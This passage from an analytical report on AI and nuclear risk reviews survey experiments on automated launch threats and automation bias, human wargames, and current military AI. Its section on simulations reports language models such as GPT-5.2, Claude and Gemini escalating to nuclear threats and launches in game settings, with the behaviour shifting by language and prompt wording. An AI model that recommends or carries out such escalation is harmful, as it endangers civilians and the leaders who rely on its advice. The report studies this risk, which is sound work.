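| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would launch | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of a mistaken launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first public sample, automation raised the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing the red line from 10.9% to 20%, but overall support for crossing it was between 42% and 47% in both versions. Many respondents may have thought Russia was bluffing, or felt that Britain had to honour its promise to defend Estonia.

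The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% whether Putin or a computer controlled the weapons, but they were less willing to fight when a computer did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. They also suggest that MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down if the threat was automated and unprecedented. Neither explanation has been tested, and the nine-point difference in willingness to fight is a net change of only about ten people among 117 MPs.

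In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. For the MPs, who are closer to the decision, the experiment supports only the claim about backing down.

The MPs also did not think automation made a mistaken launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may trust military testing more than the public does. If leaders of nuclear-armed states think the same way, fear of accidents may discourage them less from automating. In the first public sample, automation did not produce the backlash that Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted. Compared with the threat that Putin controlled, the automated threat did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament.

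An automated threat could make NATO more likely to back down and still make nuclear war more likely. In a made-up example, NATO backs down 50% of the time when Putin controls the weapons and 59% of the time when a computer does. If NATO fights, Putin launches in 20% of cases and the computer in 95%. The chance of nuclear use is then 10% under Putin and about 39% under the computer, before counting any mistaken launches. NATO would have to back down almost 90% of the time for the computer to carry no more risk than Putin, and the experiment provides no evidence of an effect that large.

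### How often people follow bad advice

Automation has a different effect when a computer only advises. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could switch answers. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

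Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice 20% of the time, those with more switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

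This curve measures reliance on AI, which is not quite the same as automation bias, because some of the advice was correct and switching was sometimes the right decision. The experiment also included few experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the low rate at the top of the scale may not describe the engineers or officers who would work with a nuclear warning system.

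In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

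Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also done much better in practice, with 77% of their answers correct compared with 52% for the public. Since there were only two possible answers, the public did barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference, because AI background had no detectable effect in the same analysis.

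The groups also differ in other ways. The members of the public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at using good advice. These figures probably overstate the aversion, because the trial count suggests that the analysis included every easier round with AI advice. If so, some people were counted as rejecting correct advice when their first answer already agreed with it.

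Comparing the AI with the human analyst is the most useful way to estimate how much AI adds to the danger. Across the trials, cadets switched 6.5% of the time with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. The rates for the young, university-educated public were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Testing mattered more to cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. If officers behave the same way, the main danger would be an AI system that seems better tested than it is. But the experiment did not compare AI with the older warning software it might replace.

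In an exercise about nuclear command, by contrast, participants discounted information from AI decision-support tools and had more confidence in human sources, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023). If the tools deserved more confidence than the participants gave them, this was an example of what Horowitz calls a trust gap.

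### When command systems are vulnerable

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to test whether a vulnerable nuclear command system leads to a first strike. Teams faced a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The game varied whether their own command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack and whether they had a cyber exploit, a way to break into their rival's system.

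Uncertainty about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Some responded more slowly and less obviously, by giving lower-level commanders advance authority to launch or by automating the response. Cyber exploits were a bigger problem because players who had one were too confident that it would work, which encouraged more aggressive counterforce campaigns.

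This is evidence against the simplest fear, that vulnerability quickly leads to a first strike. It fits better with Horowitz's argument that insecure states will take more risks with automation. A vulnerable command system could therefore raise the risk of an accident later, even if nobody panics in the first crisis.

The game was about cyber weapons, so it applies to AI only by analogy. AI that reported the locations of all of an enemy's missile launchers might encourage the same confidence as a cyber exploit. But a government can test a sensor on its own launchers, whereas an exploit may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the weakness it relies on.

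### Losing the war, or paying too much to win it

For *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), researchers from CSIS and MIT ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to failing and the Chinese team feared that defeat would threaten the Communist Party's rule. They call this "gambling for resurrection", because a leader about to lose everything may accept a terrible risk for a small chance of recovery.

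That pressure combined two of the factors. The Chinese team was losing the conventional war, and it feared defeat so much because of the political damage at home. In the earlier inequality, this damage is part of *L*, the loss from defeat. The researchers found that American diplomacy, including ways for China to end the war without humiliation, did more to prevent nuclear use than nuclear brinkmanship did.

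The game did not randomly assign Chinese teams to win or lose the conventional war. Teams that took more risks from the start might have been more likely both to lose their fleet and to use nuclear weapons. To test whether defeat itself makes nuclear use more likely, researchers could start several teams at the same point halfway through the war and randomly tell half of them that the invasion was failing.

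Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) shows that a stronger country can face a similar temptation. Americans read about a war with Iran in which the United States could continue a ground invasion and lose an estimated 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Nearly 60% approved of the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved when it would kill two million.

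In that story, the United States could win without nuclear weapons, but only with losses that many respondents did not want to accept. The conventional balance can therefore push the stronger side towards nuclear use as well, especially if its opponent cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

American officials in wargames have been more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public in surveys. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War games whose players included cabinet secretaries and four-star generals. The players generally avoided using nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Experience and responsibility may explain the difference, but the officials also played different scenarios, decades earlier, and argued with colleagues before deciding, while the survey respondents answered alone within minutes.

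A president could fall between these groups. He would have advisers, as the players did, but in a missile attack he might have no more time to decide than a survey respondent.

### Politics and AI in the same experiment

None of these studies varied both AI and the political stakes of a crisis. The closest evidence comes from an extra version of the Estonia story, which every respondent read before reading about an explicit nuclear threat. In this version, Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. Making a threat explicit is a political choice, so its effect can be compared with the effect of automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier account of the same experiments, reports the results in detail.

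Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. They put the chance at 34.3% after the ambiguous warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat that Putin controlled, and 39.1% after the automated one.

The relative effects of the explicit threat and automation on MPs' willingness to back down depend on the measure. On a seven-point scale, the explicit threat moved MPs by 0.39 points and automation added another 0.18, so the political choice to make the threat explicit accounts for about two-thirds of the total. But the share of MPs who supported crossing the red line fell by 13.3 percentage points between the ambiguous warning and the automated threat, and automation accounts for about nine of those points, or about two-thirds of the drop.

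The comparison has other weaknesses. Everyone saw the ambiguous warning first, so some people may have changed their answers just because they had more time to think. Schwartz and Horowitz also did not test an automated launch system with an ambiguous warning, where automation might have had a larger or smaller effect.

The Institute for Security and Technology held a broader exercise in Washington in April 2025 with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society (*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, 2025). Groups discussed how AI would affect warning, targeting and decision support in each of four imagined worlds, including "AI Arms Race" and "Human Controlled Stability". But the amount of AI, its governance and the degree of human oversight varied together across these worlds, so the exercise could not separate their effects.

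A better experiment would use four versions of one crisis. An officer would receive a warning from either AI or a human analyst, and the dispute would be over either a minor border post or the survival of an ally. If 10% of participants recommended a nuclear alert after a human analyst's warning and 15% did after an AI warning, researchers would need about 1,400 participants to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

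The formal models predict that AI adds more danger when the stakes are high. To detect this difference, an experiment would need about four times as many people as it would to detect an average effect of AI of the same size. This is feasible in an online survey of the public but not in a wargame with senior officials. For example, the 580 players in Schneider and colleagues' game would make up only 116 teams if they played in teams of five.

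### Comparing the effects

| What changed | Study | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy shoots down a drone instead of a crewed aircraft | Lin-Greenberg | National security professionals | More restrained retaliation |
| A computer controls the launch | Schwartz and Horowitz | British public and MPs | Public believed the threat more; MPs did not, but supported fighting less |
| Advice comes from AI instead of an analyst | Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Switched answers about equally often |
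| Own command system is vulnerable | Schneider and colleagues | 580 players | No immediate pressure for first use, but more delegation and automation |
| Invasion is close to failing | CSIS and MIT | Teams in 15 games | Greatest pressure for nuclear use |
| Winning conventionally would cost 20,000 soldiers | Sagan and Valentino | American public | Nearly 60% approved a nuclear strike |
| Nuclear threat becomes explicit | Schwartz and Horowitz | MPs | Believed it slightly more and were more willing to back down |

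The studies in this table measured different things, so it is a poor basis for ranking the factors, though conventional defeat would probably come first. A nine-point fall in support for a conventional war cannot be compared with 60% approval of a nuclear strike, and the last two Chinese and Iranian scenarios had no version in which the war was going well for comparison. The table gives better evidence about the direction of each factor's effect. Conventional failure pushed players towards nuclear use, while AI and automation affected groups differently and sometimes encouraged restraint.

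Most of these experiments also mentioned AI only in the instructions. The aircraft adviser did not explain its reasoning, show how confident it was or build a track record that people could learn from. Officers who had worked with a real system for years might trust it far more or far less than the cadets did.

Players in these studies did not risk their country or family by making the wrong choice, so some may have been bolder than a real leader would be. Others may have been more cautious because colleagues were watching. If these effects were equal in every version of a scenario, the comparison between versions could still be sound. But fear might change how people use AI, for example by making a tired officer more eager to let a machine decide.

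Researchers also write scenarios to reach a crisis, because they would learn little about nuclear weapons from a game in which diplomats settled the dispute early. The results therefore concern *u*, the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use, and not *c*, the chance that one begins. If AI made governments overconfident enough to start more crises, a game that opens with the crisis already under way would not show that effect.

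## Simulations with language models as decision-makers

Researchers can use large language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the decisions in a simulated crisis. The models generate text, which can include a decision and the reasons for it. A researcher can run the same crisis thousands of times, changing one detail each time, while organisers of a wargame with officials might manage a few dozen sessions.

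These simulations show what makes a model more likely to turn to nuclear weapons, such as a losing position or the name of the country it advises. They are weaker evidence of how much danger AI adds, because most of them don't compare the model with human leaders facing the same crisis.

### The first simulations, and a simple fix

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used a language model to run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The most escalatory was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly.

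*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran a version of Rivera's game to test whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. It used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation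 cut it by only 8%.

With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions. Without it, the model took only about six across ten games, and Elbaum and Panter tested no other model. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, other words could presumably increase it, and an official in a crisis might not choose calming ones. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a less escalatory model could still have been giving bad advice.

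### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 16 army divisions and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 140 divisions and 347 warheads. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first.

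The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, the first use of a nuclear weapon was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of being accidentally replaced by an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that it was accidental.

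| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 (threat to destroy cities) or higher | Reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of several nuclear strikes in the other, and the simulation's accident rule raised these choices to all-out war. Payne invented the accident rate, so these results are not evidence of how often real accidents would happen. They do illustrate how deliberate and accidental escalation can combine, since an error of three steps could cause all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far.

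GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. In games with no deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost all four games it played against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won six out of eight.

GPT-5.2's opponents often misread it. In one 12-turn game, Claude had almost won by turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

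### What the rules rewarded

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The game's rules explain at least part of this result. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A state that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory, and the rules did not reward a peaceful settlement. A state could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, provided its opponent did not launch one on the same turn. In one game, GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric". Real leaders, by contrast, can gain a great deal from a concession, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962.

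Payne reports that 95% of games included nuclear use, but he counts every action numbered 450 or higher as use, including the threats to destroy cities at 850 and 950. The share of games with actual nuclear use is probably somewhat lower, though still very high.

The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power, while two of the four deadline scenarios gave the models strong reasons to use nuclear weapons. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in the other, that they faced the destruction of their government and had to consider "all options".

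The best evidence that deadlines affect nuclear use comes from a scenario about mining rights, whose briefing did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games. But whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything, so the cause could have been the winner-takes-all prize rather than the deadline. To find out, Payne would have to run each scenario with and without a time limit.

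The games provide even less evidence about conventional imbalance, because Alpha always had the weaker army and was always the aggressor. Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but nobody can tell whether that was because of its role as aggressor, its larger nuclear arsenal or its weaker army.

When Claude and Gemini knew they were losing an open-ended game and chose to escalate, their actions averaged a little over 410, just below nuclear use, compared with about 185 across all open-ended turns. Losing may have made them more aggressive, but this comparison exaggerates the effect because the higher average leaves out the losing turns on which they held back.

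How far the simulations escalated depended partly on the model. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### A benchmark of single decisions

By contrast, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a single recommendation in each scenario. Its 151 scenarios cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

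In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. A language model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. In the example that Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear threat.

Across the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

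The models' advice varied widely by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and France, and 10% for the United States. North Korea and Pakistan both face opponents with stronger conventional forces, so the models may associate conventional weakness with nuclear threats. But the models also often drew on information about a country's doctrine, leaders or reputation. In a smaller follow-up test, for example, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Researchers could isolate the effect of conventional weakness by inventing a country and changing only the size of its army.

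Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option. These raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not clearly raise it for the other five models. However, one alarming sentence from an analyst only weakly represents a political crisis, and the scenarios already described serious disputes.

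The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The country, the developers' choice of model and chance all affected the advice.

### Winning and losing

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the clearest test of how losing affects a model. In its game, two invented countries compete for a resource over ten rounds. The first nine are scripted, and the model then makes the final move for the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch destroys the opponent and wins the game, and the opponent cannot retaliate.

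Touchent varied how much of the resource each country held. The losing version gave the model's country 10% and its opponent 55%, the even version gave each 30%, and the winning version gave the model's country 55% and its opponent 10%. Nine models played each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often five of them launched.

| Model | English: losing | English: even | English: winning | Japanese: losing | Japanese: even | Japanese: winning |
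|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% |

In English, the nine models launched on average 88% of the time when losing, 77% in an even contest and 64% when winning. Claude Opus changed most, from never launching in an even contest to launching nine times out of ten when losing. Haiku was an exception, since it launched more often in an even contest than when losing.

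This is evidence that losing can push a model towards nuclear use, as it did the human players in the game about Taiwan. But the losing country was short of a resource, and its army was not necessarily collapsing. With no retaliation, striking first also had almost no harmful consequences for the attacker, whereas in a real crisis between nuclear-armed states they would be enormous. The prompt stated that the models' leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

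### Thinking in Japanese

Launch rates differed greatly between languages for models that sometimes held back in English. Claude Sonnet's launch rate in an even contest fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Models that almost always launched in English generally did so in Japanese too.

To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version of the simulation in which it was already winning. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%, so the language of its reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt.

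Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons puts more emphasis on their victims. Claude mentioned moral costs more often when it reasoned in Japanese. In English, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 in which it did not. However, the model may have used moral language because it was already inclined towards restraint. Using French also cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when the model was winning, so the history of Hiroshima cannot be the whole explanation.

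Telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. A developer could easily add such an instruction for an unrelated reason, without realising that it affected advice about nuclear weapons. Two governments using the same model in different languages might also get different advice about the same crisis.

### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so it shows how much the results depend on the test.

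| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Nuclear use in fewer than 0.01% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state with no deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a state with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that could not retaliate | Launched in every English run |

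The extra chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game, compared with a single question, explain little of the gap. At the benchmark's rate, 15 decisions in a row would lead to nuclear use in fewer than 0.2% of games. Touchent, like the benchmark, asked for only one decision, and got a launch every time.

The incentives better explain the difference in results. Payne and Touchent built games that a model could win by escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and kept no score. In Payne's games, each side could also respond to the other's escalation by escalating further, so a crisis could become much more severe than it was at the start. Jensen's benchmark included milder situations in which nuclear use would have made no sense, which lowered its average.

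GPT-5.2's behavior depends on the setting in which it is tested. The benchmark is probably a better guide to how a model answers an official who asks what to do next, while Payne's games may better show how a system behaves when a military has told it to pursue victory through a long crisis.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all three models in Payne's games. The successors' behaviour is hard to predict from these results, since even two models from the same company and generation can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 0% of even contests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93%.

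### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

In all of these studies, the model's answer was final. In a real crisis, a leader would have to decide whether to follow it, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of that decision.

A model that sometimes recommends nuclear threats can make them more or less common, depending on the leader it advises. Suppose a model recommends a threat in 15% of crises, independently of the leader's own judgment, and the leader follows the model in one in five of the cases where they disagree. A leader who would have made a threat in 10% of crises without the model then makes one in 11%. A more aggressive leader who would have made one in 20% of crises makes one in 19%.

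Variation among a model's answers could matter more than its average answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to the same question, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An official who already wanted to make the threat could then show colleagues only the answer that supported it. The AI would then help to justify a political decision that came first.

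Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together, and collecting experts' answers to the study's scenarios as a baseline. They also recommend testing the complete systems that governments use, because the instructions and documents a government adds could change a model's answers.

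## AI in nuclear-armed militaries now

No government says it has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which the models had in these simulations. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some nuclear work was continuing, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack.

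That makes AI less likely to issue a launch order, but it could still add to the risk of nuclear war. Software used to plan a conventional war may also select targets close to an enemy's nuclear forces, and analysts who use AI to study a rival's army may also brief a president in a crisis.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. Participants assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3 but did not say which parts. Mishra and Reiner describe the systems now entering NC3 as narrow tools for jobs such as monitoring, translation, operator training and predicting when equipment will fail.

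### Early warning

The clearest example already in use is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors. The data used to be stored in separate systems, so operators could not see it all at once. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD credits Pathfinder with helping operators assess threats faster.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Oko, the Soviet system that reported sunlit clouds as missiles, needed a better filter of this kind, but a filter that rejects too much could also discard the tracks of real missiles.

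In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, asked companies for software that would merge radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into a single picture of space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arriving, with a target of two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the project to missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which targets to use scarce interceptors on.

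Those three seconds hardly matter to a president with ten minutes to decide, but the merging matters more. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked alerts against separate sensors, and a combined picture could make that harder. The Defense Innovation Unit wants the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and the sources of its data, which would help an officer trace an alert to one faulty radar. But it also wants alerts that can feed automated processes, so a machine might act on an alert before any officer has looked at it. These are requirements in a request for proposals, not features of a working system, and the request does not mention nuclear launch.

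### Predicting a launch

Some American planners want to use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop missiles before they are launched. They call this "left of launch", and it requires good predictions of what an enemy is about to do.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI could draw the United States into pre-emptive attacks this way. Its main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were correct. Unless we know what the software was predicting, this is little evidence of how well it would predict a nuclear launch. A system could predict routine troop movements well and still fail on a rare event.

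The company also claims to have helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan. Its officials told Politico that they had spotted harmless movements at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. If true, this is the kind of benefit optimists expect from AI, but the only evidence so far is the company's own account. The Air Force is paying for the software, but the contract doesn't show that commanders rely on it to predict nuclear attacks.

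### Communications, maintenance and delivery vehicles

AI that guards nuclear communications could detect intruders before they block or forge a message. It could also mistake a healthy link for a compromised one and cut it, and commanders might interpret the silence as part of an attack. Whether the AI could cut a link this way depends on how much it can do without an operator, which Scharre and Depp's brief description does not cover.

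Using AI for maintenance carries less risk. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that information about America's Minuteman III missiles is scattered across 60 disconnected systems, and that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to search it. A wrong answer might leave a missile out of service, but would not make anyone think an attack had begun. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with such uses, as long as a tool bought for maintenance cannot be used for decisions about weapons without new tests and approval.

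Among delivery vehicles, Russia's Poseidon underwater drone remains the main example. President Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its nuclear power unit running. A drone that crosses an ocean out of contact must navigate by itself, but it could do so with older automation. Russia has not explained how much of Poseidon's guidance uses machine learning. North Korea also claims to have tested a nuclear-capable underwater drone. These drones are slow, so they suit retaliation better than a surprise attack. Their main danger is that they have no crew to notice a mistake, and people on shore may be unable to recall them.

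| Function | Example | Country | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Pathfinder | US and Canada | Fielded |
| Early warning | Filter for false missile tracks | US | In development in 2024 |
| Early warning | Merged picture of space and missile threats | US | Planned |
| Intelligence and planning | Analysis for the Iran campaign | US | Fielded in a conventional war |
| Strategic prediction | Rhombus Power's platform | US | Under contract, with only the company's claims about nuclear crises |
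| Communications security | Cyber defence of NC3 | US | Under way, extent unclear |
| Targeting | Gospel, which processes battlefield data | Israel | Fielded in conventional war |
| Maintenance | Interface for Minuteman III records | US | Planned |
| Delivery vehicles | Poseidon | Russia | Tested, role of AI unclear |

China is missing from the table because its public record consists mostly of general statements. SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. These signs are much weaker evidence than a named system with a known function would be.

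### Faster targeting in Iran

The United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. Agahi reports that this made targeting much faster. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader and many of his security officials, and badly damaged the country's missile production. The New Republic credits AI with much of this success, but spies, intercepted messages and air superiority could also explain much of it.

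Faster targeting can leave less time to check each target. Suppose a headquarters has 200 hours of reviewers' time each day. Reviewers can spend two hours on each of 100 proposed targets, but only 12 minutes on each if AI raises the number to 1,000. The headquarters could hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets, but a commander in a hurry may do neither.

Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Her example is the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. AI was used in the campaign, but that does not establish that it selected the school, and people working from old or mistaken information could have made the same error without it.

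Iran is also a poor test of whether AI can disarm a nuclear power. Factories and headquarters do not move, so an attacker can still hit one a day after identifying it, while a mobile missile launcher may be gone before the weapon arrives. The attackers also did not have to worry that a single surviving missile would destroy one of their cities.

The war may still affect what nuclear-armed states fear. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in Iran when he wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. A government that sees an enemy kill another country's leaders so quickly has more reason to delegate launch authority or build something like Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was killed. It could take either step even if AI's contribution in Iran was modest.

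### Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers

The nearest real test of an AI-assisted conventional attack on nuclear forces was Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, hid drones in trucks and had the trucks driven close to Russian air bases. It then opened the roofs by remote control and sent 117 drones at parked aircraft. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought about 20 were hit, with around 10 of those destroyed.

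Some of the aircraft were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. They had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them. This was an example of entanglement, because Ukraine could not destroy the conventional threat without also destroying part of Russia's nuclear force.

AI probably played a small part in Ukraine's drone operation inside Russia. Ukraine said that each drone had its own human pilot, connected through Russian mobile networks. According to the SBU, drones that lost their signal switched to AI to complete a planned route and strike their assigned target. The SBU has not published how many did so. AI may have allowed some drones to strike despite jamming, but people planned the operation for about 18 months, chose the targets and smuggled the drones in. The hardest part was getting small drones thousands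 of kilometres into Russia, which Ukraine did by truck.

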